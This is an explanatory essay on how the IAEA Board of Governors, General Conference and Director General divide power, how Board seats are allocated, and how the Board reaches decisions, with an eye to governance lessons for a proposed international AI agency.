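# How the IAEA Board of Governors and Director General work in practice, and what that suggests for an AI agency

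## The agency, its two governing bodies and its chief executive

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with about 180 member states. It helps countries use nuclear science and technology for peaceful purposes, and it sends inspectors to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Two bodies of government delegates govern it. The General Conference, which includes all member states, meets once a year, and the Board of Governors, which has 35 members, makes most of the decisions between these meetings. A Director General heads the staff, known as the Secretariat. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, sets the powers of the two bodies and the Director General.

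### How the agency began

The United Nations first tried to bring atomic energy under international control in 1946, when it set up an Atomic Energy Commission. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the IAEA's archives, describes six years of nearly fruitless debate in the commission over how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure. The attempt failed, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. He called for an agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and allocate it to peaceful uses.

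The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the idea quietly while Washington drafted a statute with seven other governments. Washington sent the draft to Moscow in July 1955 and to 84 states in August, and 40 of them returned comments. A working group of twelve states, including both superpowers, revised the text in the first half of 1956. That autumn, 86 states met in New York for the Conference on the Statute and left the part on the Board essentially unchanged. The Statute was signed by 70 states.

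The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, when the eighteenth state ratified it. Under Article XXI, those eighteen had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The drafters clearly wanted atomic powers in the agency, although Canada, France and the United Kingdom could have met this requirement without the United States or the Soviet Union.

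Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two jobs: to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nothing it supplies or supervises serves a military purpose. In 1957 these jobs were part of a single bargain. A country that wanted a reactor or fuel could ask the agency for help, and in return it promised to keep the project peaceful and admit inspectors (Articles XI and XII). But countries mostly bought their reactors and fuel from one another, and the agency never became the clearing house that Eisenhower had in mind. Its work checking for military use, however, grew far beyond what the founders had planned.

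### Who decides what

Articles V, VI and VII cover the Conference, the Board and the staff respectively. But the division of power is easier to see if you follow each kind of decision from one body to the next.

| Matter | Who starts it | Who settles it | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Director General drafts, Board submits | Conference approves or sends it back | XIV |
| Choice of Director General | Board appoints | Conference approves | VII |
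| New member | Board recommends | Conference approves | IV |
| Inspection agreement with a state | Secretariat negotiates | Board approves | VI, and practice |
| Breach of an agreement | Inspectors report, Director General passes it on | Board decides, then informs all members and the UN | XII |
| Suspension of a persistent violator | Board recommends | Conference, by two-thirds | XIX |
| Change to the Statute | Any member proposes, Board comments | Conference by two-thirds, then two-thirds of all members ratify | XVIII |
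| Hiring of staff | Director General | Director General, under the Board's regulations | VII |

The Conference decides many matters, but nearly always by acting on something the Board has submitted. It can reject the Board's budget, giving its reasons, or refuse the Board's candidate for Director General, but it cannot write a budget or appoint a candidate of its own. The main exception is amending the Statute, where the Board may only offer observations. Article V requires the Conference to approve the agency's reports to the UN but expressly exempts reports of non-compliance, which the Board sends to the Security Council and the General Assembly on its own authority.

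Article VI gives the Board the power to carry out the agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the Conference. Some members hold their seats because they lead in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the rest, mostly by region. Each member has one vote, and most questions need only a simple majority, though the Board prefers to act without voting. According to IAEA's *Board of Governors*, its routine work includes examining the accounts, programme and budget, considering applications for membership, and approving safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards.

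The Board generally meets five times a year, in March, in June, twice in September and in November. The September meetings fall just before and just after the Conference. New members take their seats when the Conference closes, so the second September meeting is the first of the new Board. The November meeting directly follows the meeting of the committee that deals with technical assistance, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). The Statute doesn't set this calendar. Article VI lets the Board meet whenever it decides to, so it can also meet at short notice in an emergency.

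The Conference normally meets for one week in September. Its main business, according to Mayhew (2024) in *The IAEA General Conference*, is resolutions that review the past year's work and give direction for the next. Delegates negotiate the difficult texts in a Committee of the Whole, open to every member, and then take them to the full meeting, the Plenary. Much of the drafting happens over the summer. By custom, the European Union brings the resolution on inspections, Australia the one on nuclear safety, and the Group of 77, a coordinating group of developing countries, the one on technical cooperation. If delegates are still arguing at midnight on Friday, the President of the Conference will often move to "stop the clock", and they continue into Saturday. The Director General also calls a special session if the Board or a majority of members requests one.

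Article VII gives the Director General the formal role of a manager. He or she is the "chief administrative officer", serves four-year terms, and works under the authority and control of the Board. The post has some independence, because neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Director General is also responsible for hiring staff, and must consider competence first and then wide geographical spread.

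Even hiring at the IAEA can be political. In November 2026 ABC News reported that Ukraine objected to a plan by the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, to a senior post (*Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*, 2026). Grossi defended the appointment as a routine personnel matter (Digges, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, 2026).

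### The treaty and the inspections

Joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to admit inspectors. Under its Statute, the agency can apply **safeguards** only to its own projects or where the states concerned request them. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material is going to weapons. A separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), made this system nearly universal. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Mayhew notes that many of those states insisted on a clause protecting their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The NPT has no inspectorate or governing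 board of its own. It relies on the IAEA, which was already a decade old when the treaty opened for signature and whose Board governments had designed for other purposes.

A **safeguards agreement** is the treaty between a state and the agency that gives inspectors their rights. The kind that the NPT requires, called "comprehensive", covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state declares what it holds and where, keeps records and reports changes. Inspectors check the records against what they find. They count and measure items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The aim is to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. The agency sets that at eight kilograms for plutonium. States outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, have narrower agreements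 that cover only particular sites or material, and the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

After the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that inspections under comprehensive agreements could miss what a state did not declare. Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors had been visiting its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, in some cases in other buildings at the same complex. In response, the agency introduced the **Additional Protocol**, a second agreement based on a model text that the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. Well over a hundred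 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

### Which body is supreme

Governments argued over which body should rank higher before either existed. Mayhew reports that in the 1956 negotiations many states wanted the Conference to rank above the Board, and wanted the Board's elected members to outnumber those who held seats because of their technology. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. The final text did not explicitly rank either body above the other. It gave the Board most of the power to initiate decisions and the Conference most of the power to approve them, so their rank has been open to argument ever since.

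Iran has pressed the point hardest in recent years. A document from August 2012 records its request for a Conference debate on the "efficiency and effectiveness" of decision-making (Iran Watch, 2012). Iran planned to enlarge the Board and move much of the Board's authority to the Conference, where Iran had more allies, according to The National's *Under renewed IAEA pressure, Iran seeks to blunt UN nuke agency's powers*. The agency had just reported that Iran was obstructing its investigation of a suspected weapons-research site. Iran was therefore probably acting out of self-interest, but its argument may still have merit.

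Iran starts from Article IV, which bases the agency on the sovereign equality of its members, and reasons that all of them should therefore take part directly in decisions that affect their sovereign rights. Instead, its delegate complained in IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2015), the Conference mostly discusses what the Board has agreed in advance, and some technologically advanced states enjoy a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of that Board. Cuba agreed, and Algeria wanted a more representative Board. The share of members with Board seats has fallen, which gives them some support. It was more than a third in 1957, when, as Egypt once pointed out, 23 of the 60 members had seats, and it is less than a fifth today.

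France replied at the same meeting that the agency was "far from being at the bottom of the class" among international bodies, and that states outside the Board could still ask to speak there. Germany wanted members to finish ratifying the Board enlargement they had adopted in 1999 before considering anything further. A year later, the United States saw no need even for a working group on the subject (IAEA, *Record of the Eleventh Meeting*, 2017).

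Britain's delegate was blunter, calling the Board "indeed the Agency's highest policy-making body" in IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2017) and telling members to pay more heed to it than to any other. On this account, the Conference sets broad directions for the Secretariat, and the Board oversees how specific instructions are carried out. Britain and Iran agreed that the Conference was not the highest body, but Iran objected to this. Cuba's delegate maintained that the Conference already was the highest body.

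Britain's description of the Board as "highest" is hard to fault on inspections and breaches, because the Conference has no formal part in those decisions. It is too strong for money, membership and changes to the Statute, where the Board needs the Conference's agreement. Iran's claim that the full assembly is the main policy-making body in other international organisations also has an awkward exception in the United Nations, where the fifteen-member Security Council, not the General Assembly, can order sanctions.

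During the 2015 negotiations on the safeguards resolution (IAEA, 2015), Australia refused a new paragraph partly because it thought the Board was the place to discuss how the Secretariat uses information about states. Iran's note in the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (2024) would instead shift much more to the General Conference, reserving for it all long-term and strategic decisions, especially those affecting a member's sovereign rights or national security. A finding that a state had broken its safeguards agreement would very likely count as such a decision. Some 180 governments would then have to judge the case, either during their one-week meeting in September or in a special session. The accused state would have a vote, whereas on the Board it has one only if it holds a seat.

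People who want an international agency for artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model. OpenAI's leaders did so in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same year. The model appeals because rival powers built the IAEA together during the Cold War, and it has both inspected and promoted a dangerous technology for almost seventy years. How well its governance would suit AI depends on how the Board, the Conference and the Director General have acted when member states badly disagreed.

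## How states get onto the Board

Article VI of the Statute sets out two steps for filling the Board's 35 seats. Around June, the outgoing Board designates some members for the coming year, based on how advanced their nuclear technology is. In September, the General Conference elects the rest for two years.

### The formula, seat by seat

The outgoing Board first picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium and other source materials. The Statute names eight areas, and the Board then adds the most advanced state from each area that has none of the ten. The number of designated seats therefore depends on how many areas the ten come from. In practice they come from five, so the Board adds three more states, making thirteen designated seats. If they came from six, the Board would shrink by one, because nothing in Article VI replaces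 the lost seat.

The Conference then fills 22 elected seats. Twenty of these belong to particular areas: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to South East Asia and the Pacific and to the Far East. North America has none, but its only two members, the United States and Canada, both hold designated seats. Of the last two elected seats, one rotates among the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The other rotates among the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and Africa. Half the elected members leave each September and cannot stand for the next term, whereas the Board can redesignate a state every year.

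On the Board that took office in September 2026, for example, eleven members still had a year to serve from the election that IAEA (2025) reported. The Conference chose eleven more on 17 September, and Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) lists them.

| Area | Designated, 2026–27 | Elected to 2027 | Elected to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico |
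| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | – | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | – |

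The Middle East and South Asia has three elected members where the Statute guarantees two, and South East Asia and the Pacific has two where it guarantees one. Those two areas therefore hold the floating seats for now.

The Board doesn't say which designated members are world leaders and which lead only their area. Mayhew found that it made this distinction explicit only in 1957. Presumably Argentina, Australia and South Africa hold their seats as area leaders, and the other ten hold theirs as world leaders.

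The September election is seldom competitive. Each area group uses its own procedures to decide whose turn it is, and the Conference usually confirms the choice. The Philippines, for example, won its seat by acclamation in 2025 as the Far East's consensus nominee, according to *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025).

The ban on re-election also has a gap, because it covers only the elected seats. Belgium held a designated seat in 2024–25 and won an elected one when it expired. Brazil did the same in 2026. A state that can move between the two categories may stay on the Board for years without a break while its neighbours wait for a seat.

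### Who counts as "most advanced"

Together, the 2024 and 2025 editions of the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* show that Belgium's designated seat passed to the Netherlands for 2025–26. It then passed to Italy for 2026–27. Countries' relative standing in nuclear technology doesn't change that quickly. Italy closed its last power reactor in 1990 and the Netherlands runs one, while South Korea runs more than two dozen and exports them, yet has to compete for an elected seat. Reactors aren't the only measure, and the Netherlands has a large uranium enrichment plant, but the annual change looks much more like governments taking turns than a fresh judgement of merit. The governments have not published the terms of any such arrangement.

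The Board once tried to work out what "most advanced" means. In June 1995 it set up an expert group, open to all members, which two Japanese ambassadors chaired in turn. The group's list, attached to IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), had seven criteria: reactors, the nuclear fuel cycle, safety, research, uses such as medicine and farming, contributions to international work, and safeguards and non-proliferation. Each criterion had indicators. Some were countable, such as generating capacity, tonnes of fuel reprocessed or researchers with doctorates, while others required a yes or no, or some kind of grade. The group considered a few indicators, including "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", difficult to measure at all.

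The members broadly supported the list but could not agree on how much each item should count. The weights would largely have determined the winners. Total generating capacity, for instance, favours large countries, while capacity per head favours small ones with many reactors. The list also included NPT membership, a criterion that would have counted against India, which has never joined. The group marked the whole non-proliferation criterion as disputed, along with financial contributions to the agency.

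An earlier working group had run into much the same problem. In 1988 it tried apportioning the Board's seats by six different measures, including population, nuclear power and money paid to the agency, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In 1997 the Chairman of the Board, Peter Walker, doubted that agreement on weights was "absolutely necessary or perhaps even possible". He proposed that the Board treat the expert group's list as guidance instead. His proposal was part of a larger package that collapsed, and according to Mayhew nobody has tried anything comparable since.

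Without agreed criteria, the Board mostly designates the states it designated the year before. A state's conduct rarely affects its designation, although the Board dropped South Africa in 1977 over apartheid. When the Board designated Russia again in June 2026, the European Union called it "unacceptable" that a designated member was violating another member's territory, but acknowledged that the decision was based on Article VI and took note of it (European Union, 2026).

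### From 23 seats to 35

The designated seats go back to the American draft of 1955, which proposed a Board of sixteen. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to other leading producers and contributors of nuclear material, and six to states elected by the Conference. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt thought countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading supplier of uranium, replied that there would be no agency without the producers.

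The twelve-state working group settled on a Board of 23 seats in 1956. India objected to the designated seats, warning of "a colonial situation", but they stayed. The eight regions India proposed became the Statute's areas almost unchanged. The first Board had ten members designated for their technology, three designated as producers of raw material or suppliers of technical assistance, and ten elected.

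Three of the ten elected seats were floating seats, and they were disputed from the start. South Africa later described an unwritten gentlemen's agreement from the 1956 talks, under which one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, and two to Latin America. Some governments denied being party to it. In the first election, in 1957, Morocco stood for the Africa and Middle East seat and lost, and the floating seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey.

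The 1960 Conference asked the Board for an amendment to fix this. Argentina wanted two new designated seats, one for each of the aggrieved areas. Iraq and Mexico proposed adding two elected seats and guaranteeing three of the elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Their proposal prevailed. The Soviet Union complained that the West had an "automatic voting majority". It wanted to divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries so that no camp could outvote the other two, but it never formally proposed this.

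The 1961 Conference approved by acclamation an amendment to enlarge the Board, then again failed to elect an African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The new seats could not be filled until enough states ratified the amendment, so Britain proposed a stopgap in which two African states would join the Board with every right except a vote. A few governors called this "second-class membership", but none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia took these non-voting places after the 1962 Conference, which again elected no African state. The amendment took effect in February 1963 and increased the Board to 25 members.

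The NPT prompted the next enlargement. It would require most countries to accept inspections overseen by a Board on which few of them sat, and in 1968 a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons called for a broader Board. A special committee of the Board spent more than a year on the question. Pakistan argued that if there had to be permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The United States acknowledged in the same debate that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". By February 1970 there were eight competing proposals, and the Board sent five to the IAEA's General Conference without recommending any.

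The Conference voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, for a Board of 34 members. The Soviet bloc had wanted a smaller Board and objected to the extra designated seats for Western Europe. The amendment abolished the special category for producers and suppliers, made Africa a separate area, and combined the Middle East and South Asia into one area. It took effect in June 1973.

China got its seat far more easily. When the People's Republic joined in 1984, the Board recommended raising the number of world leaders from nine to ten, "unanimously and even without any discussion", and the Conference agreed the same year. The change took legal effect only in 1989 according to the IAEA, or 1990 according to Mayhew, but China has held a designated seat since 1984, and the Board has had 35 members since then.

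Pakistan noticed the contrast. Since 1977 it had been asking, with Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya and Nigeria, for five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but 15 per cent of the Board's seats. States in the two areas waited over nine years on average between turns on the Board, while those elsewhere waited less than six. The sponsors later cut their request to two seats and still failed. This strongly suggests that the Board could quickly find a seat for a major power that everybody wanted to take part, but that members felt no such urgency about a claim based on fair shares.

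### The amendment that never took effect

The argument over elected seats lasted 22 years. Spain proposed a Board that would grow automatically with the membership, and several West European states later backed versions with 44 seats. Belgium supported Spain's formula partly because it preserved the "blocking third", the share of votes that can stop a decision requiring two-thirds. By 1997 the dispute over the number of seats had merged with disputes over criteria and over which area each state belonged to. Walker's package tried to settle all three together with a Board of 41. The balance between areas was so fine that seats were counted in thirds, because three areas share each floating seat. African states and Morocco put forward rival plans, and the package failed.

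On 1 October 1999, the Conference approved an amendment, based on a Japanese proposal, that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. Designated seats would rise from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. The President of the Conference announced that the long-standing problem was resolved, but the amendment is still not in force more than 25 years later.

The first obstacle is that two-thirds of all members must ratify the amendment, and the number required rises as new states join. It was 96 in 2007 and 120 in 2025. By then 68 states had accepted, just eight more than in 2017. At that pace the amendment would need another half-century even if no new states joined. Governments have little reason to hurry, because those that already sit on the Board regularly would gain little and have to share power with eight more members, while the others would only wait slightly less time for a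 seat.

The second and worse obstacle is that the amendment requires a list placing every member state in one of the eight areas. Both the Board and the Conference must approve the list by 90 per cent of those present and voting. Four members could defeat it in the Board if all 35 voted, and sixteen states could defeat it in the Conference if 150 voted.

The 90 per cent threshold was largely a concession to the Arab states over Israel. Geographically, Israel belongs in the Middle East and South Asia area, whose members have never admitted it. In July 1998, Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in that area before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". They also wanted each area to control its own membership. In June 1999, Slovenia, as chair of the Board, proposed raising the Conference's threshold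 for approving the list from two-thirds to 90 per cent. Later changes to the list would need consensus within every area they affected.

Governments settled the immediate disagreement by giving the Arab states an effective veto over the list. About twenty Arab states belong to the agency, enough to defeat the list in the Conference without help. Three are on the 2026–27 Board, so they would need one ally to defeat it there. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several. The obvious compromise would be to put Israel in another region. A paper from a group of states working on the problem, then chaired by Slovenia, suggested Western Europe, but the proposal did not gain support.

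### States without an area

The Statute distributes Board seats by area but doesn't specify which states belong to each area. The area groups decide that themselves. They have no duty to admit any state, and the Secretariat has no say. A member that no group will admit is known in Vienna as an **arealess state** and cannot be elected to the Board.

In 1996 the President of the Conference read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that this was really about Israel. The next year, Walker drafted a list based on geography that put both Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. He stressed that the placement was only for elections. This assurance made no difference, and the number of states without an area grew to seventeen by 2023.

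Kazakhstan was the most persistent of the arealess states and had been seeking admission to the Far East group since 2009. Its exclusion was odd, because it is the world's largest producer of uranium and the IAEA's Statute mentions source materials as a qualification for the Board. In 2023 it put a non-binding resolution to the Conference urging the groups to be flexible, which passed by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions (Davenport, 2023, *States Pass Resolution to Reform IAEA Board*). Argentina, as chair of the group of states formed to help the arealess states, later suggested that a group that had ignored an application should give up one of its elected seats for a single term, but this also failed.

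Kazakhstan set out its grievances in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam had endorsed its application in writing. The Philippines had expressed support in 2021 but done nothing further. South Korea had promised its backing in two joint statements by heads of state, the second on condition that Kazakhstan's entry did not affect South Korea's own position on the Board. Kazakhstan accused South Korea of breaking its promise.

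South Korea's caution is understandable given the Far East's few elected seats. China and Japan could be generous because both hold designated seats. The other members share one guaranteed elected seat and occasionally get a floating one. Kazakhstan would be the sixth state sharing them. If the six took equal turns in the guaranteed seat alone, each would serve two years in every twelve.

The paper ended with a warning that Kazakhstan might nominate itself for the Board, and it did so just before the September 2025 Conference, against the Philippines. A contested vote would have forced delegates to choose between the Far East's nominee and a state that most of them had supported in 2023, and to consider whether a state outside every area could lawfully take an area's seat. After intense bargaining, much of it on the floor of the plenary hall, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan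 and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its name to go on a separate ballot from Kyrgyzstan's. Mayhew suggests it may have wanted any refusal to be specific and fairly public.

The Philippines got its seat, and on 21 November 2025 Kazakhstan became the Far East group's eighth member, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025). Kyrgyzstan was not among the eight. Kazakhstan achieved more by threatening to disrupt the election for a few days than it had by asking for sixteen years, though the threat was probably credible only because the 2023 vote had shown how many states supported Kazakhstan.

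The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts* notes that Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal had also joined an area since 2023. Twelve states remained without one in September 2026: Fiji, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tajikistan, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu. Most of them have not accepted the 1999 amendment, even though only that amendment would guarantee them an area.

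### Efficiency against equality

The best argument for designated seats is that the agency needs certain states more than they need it. Even India, which did not favor great-power privilege, accepted in 1969 that the Board's makeup had to reflect both geography and the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". A Board without the United States, Russia or China could pass resolutions about nuclear technology but would lack the money and expertise to do much more. Those governments would also be less likely to trust the Board with inspections if an election could remove them from it.

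The United States made a separate argument for keeping the Board small in 1987, when it circulated a list of objections to a 44-member Board. It said that consensus would be harder to reach, the Chair's consultations would take more effort, and the Board might turn from an executive body into a second legislature. Five West European governments answered that a larger Board would ease the pressure on the Chair and give more countries a sense of responsibility for the agency. Neither side could prove its case. The Board had already grown by half since 1957 and continued to function, but that doesn't show it could keep growing indefinitely.

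Supporters of a more equal Board, such as Iran, appeal to the sovereign equality of members. The Philippines argued in 1988 that an organisation open to all states could not justify different classes of membership on its Board. Developing countries also objected to the ban on re-election, which applies only to elected members. They said no other international organisation imposed one. In 1977, when the United States wanted technical advancement and financial support to count alongside geography, Niger questioned this standard of merit. It thought it absurd that regions including the principal uranium producers should struggle to be heard.

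The argument from capability is convincing for a handful of states, but it doesn't explain why a designated seat should rotate among Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy while South Korea waits its turn for an elected one. Nor does it justify leaving twelve members unable to be elected. Assigning each of them to an area wouldn't add seats to the Board, so the worry about efficiency doesn't apply. It would disadvantage the existing members of each group, who would wait longer for their turns, and the governments that refuse to sit in a group with Israel.

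Africa's claim to more seats is harder to meet because either the Board would have to grow or other states would lose seats. Walker's 1997 list had 27 African members and 23 West European ones, yet Western Europe had eight seats and Africa about five. In 1982 Nigeria had suggested redistributing the existing seats to avoid the objection to a larger Board, but that would have taken some from sitting members, and the proposal was not adopted.

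## How the Board reaches a decision

No member of the Board has a veto. The United States, Russia and China can each stop a resolution in the UN Security Council, but any of them can lose a vote on the Board.

Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a quorum is two-thirds of the governors, or 24. Most proposals pass if more governors vote yes than no, and fail on a tie. Governors who abstain count as not voting.

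A few questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting. The Statute requires this only for the amount of the budget. The Board's own rules add the appointment of the Director General, changes to those rules, and the reopening of any question within four months of a decision on it. The Board can add other kinds of question by a simple majority, but it has not added findings that a state broke its safeguards agreement.

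These rules set no minimum number of yes votes, so in theory one governor could pass a resolution if all the others present abstained. Nothing that extreme happens, but in 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council with fewer than half its members voting in favour.

### Deciding without a vote

The Board usually acts by **consensus**, meaning it adopts a decision without a vote if no member formally objects. Diplomats call the habit of negotiating towards consensus the "Vienna spirit".

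An ordinary agenda item starts with a Secretariat paper recommending an action. According to *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr 2024), a legal study by a Finnish nuclear diplomat in Vienna, regional and political groups speak first, then individual Board members, then other IAEA members attending as observers. The chair then sums up and announces what he or she thinks the Board has decided, and this becomes the decision if nobody objects. With many reports, the Board only "takes note", which means it acknowledges the report without endorsing its contents.

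Consensus on the Board requires less agreement than the word implies. In September 1994, for example, the Board discussed whether a working group on its own composition should continue for another year. According to the record published by the IAEA, Italy said it "could go along with" the recommendation but would rather the group looked at "some" relevant aspects than "all" of them. Argentina and Brazil "did not oppose" it but preferred India's wording. Switzerland thought the simplest course might be to give up trying to improve the Statute, but still supported continuing the group.

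Governors who do object usually say which words they object to. When the Board debated stronger inspections in the 1990s, Brazil made what in Vienna counts as an offer to negotiate, saying it had "some difficulty in accepting the present wording" of one paragraph but saw "scope for consensus after some adjustments". Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) quotes the record.

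The chair does much of the negotiating, often before the meeting. A US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks (2009) describes how the chair, Taos Feroukhi, consulted Board members from 20 January to the end of February 2009 but found no consensus on a new Director General. During the meeting, the chair controls the debate and rules on procedure, and a ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. Fyhr notes that chairs often rely on precedent, even though precedents have no clear legal status on the Board. For example, the rules allow the Board to settle the budget by a two-thirds vote, but by custom it never votes on the budget.

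Consensus is useful mainly because governments find it harder to disown a decision they let through. This matters because the agency cannot force states to cooperate. It needs host states to admit its inspectors and members to fund its programmes. A state that loses a vote can also use the division to discredit the result. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that the resolution was "nonconsensually adopted" (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

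Seeking consensus delays decisions, as in the 22-year argument over enlarging the Board, and sometimes prevents them. Consensus can also conceal pressure. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, recalls ambassadors coming to his office because they faced "career ending threats" if they did not support a safeguards agreement for a state outside the NPT (Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*). The state was almost certainly India, whose agreement the Board approved without a vote in 2008.

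### How eight opponents became none

A dispute over nuclear fuel shows what happens when a government stops waiting for consensus. Russia offered to keep a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, at Angarsk in Siberia. A country whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons could buy from the reserve through the IAEA. It would then have less reason to build an enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. Several developing countries suspected that the real aim was to get them to give up their right to enrich.

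The Board considered Russia's fuel bank plan in June 2009 without approving it, and further talks before September made little progress. In November Russia asked for a vote and won 23 to 8, with 3 abstentions and Azerbaijan absent, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela.

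A year later the Board voted on a similar reserve that the IAEA itself would own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had pledged $50 million, and governments another $100 million. On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the plan by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions and Pakistan absent. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* compares the two votes country by country.

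None of the eight opponents voted yes. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Pakistan stayed out of the room to dissociate itself from the decision, according to AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010). Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela switched from voting no to abstaining, and two new members, Ecuador and Tunisia, also abstained. India and Kenya, which had abstained in 2009, voted yes.

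The United States had lobbied heavily for this. It had also given governments more time, because some had resented being hurried over Angarsk. The plan promised, in several sentences, that countries using the bank would keep every right to develop their own fuel production. A US official told Horner that the plan's tone resulted from those discussions. But the Angarsk resolution had promised much the same thing in fewer words, so the wording alone probably didn't change many votes. Time, lobbying and changes in the Board's membership seem at least as important.

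India's change had more to do with its own position. Recipients had to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, so India could not have drawn on the bank, but it announced that it wanted to be a supplier. A US official took the vote as a sign of closer cooperation between the United States and India.

Although nobody intended to oppose the decision, holding a vote let the six abstainers show their reservations without blocking it. Under consensus, they would have had to either object and block the decision or let it through as if they had no reservations.

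### The Syria resolution, from draft to vote

Six months later the same 35 states faced a much harder question. In September 2007 Israel had bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished reactor for producing plutonium. Syria denied this and gave inspectors little help for three years. On 24 May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

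Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United States and nine European governments sponsored a draft resolution to find Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report the case to the Security Council. Under IAEA rules, a draft should normally reach governors by the day before the meeting that considers it. This one was circulating by Monday 6 June, and the Board voted on Thursday afternoon.

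Arms Control Wonk's *A Bridge Too Far* (2011), an account from Vienna by the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, describes the days before the vote. The resolution's sponsors already had a simple majority on Monday, but they could still amend the text until the vote. They could have offered a weaker version that warned Syria to cooperate by September. The United States considered finding Syria in non-compliance without immediately referring it to the UN Security Council. It asked around, learned that this change would turn only one abstention into a yes, and dropped the idea.

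So the sponsors put essentially their original text to the vote and won by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Japan, Singapore, Cameroon and the United Arab Emirates had joined the thirteen. Washington had passed up an eighteenth vote, which would have made a majority of the whole Board, apparently because it valued the referral more.

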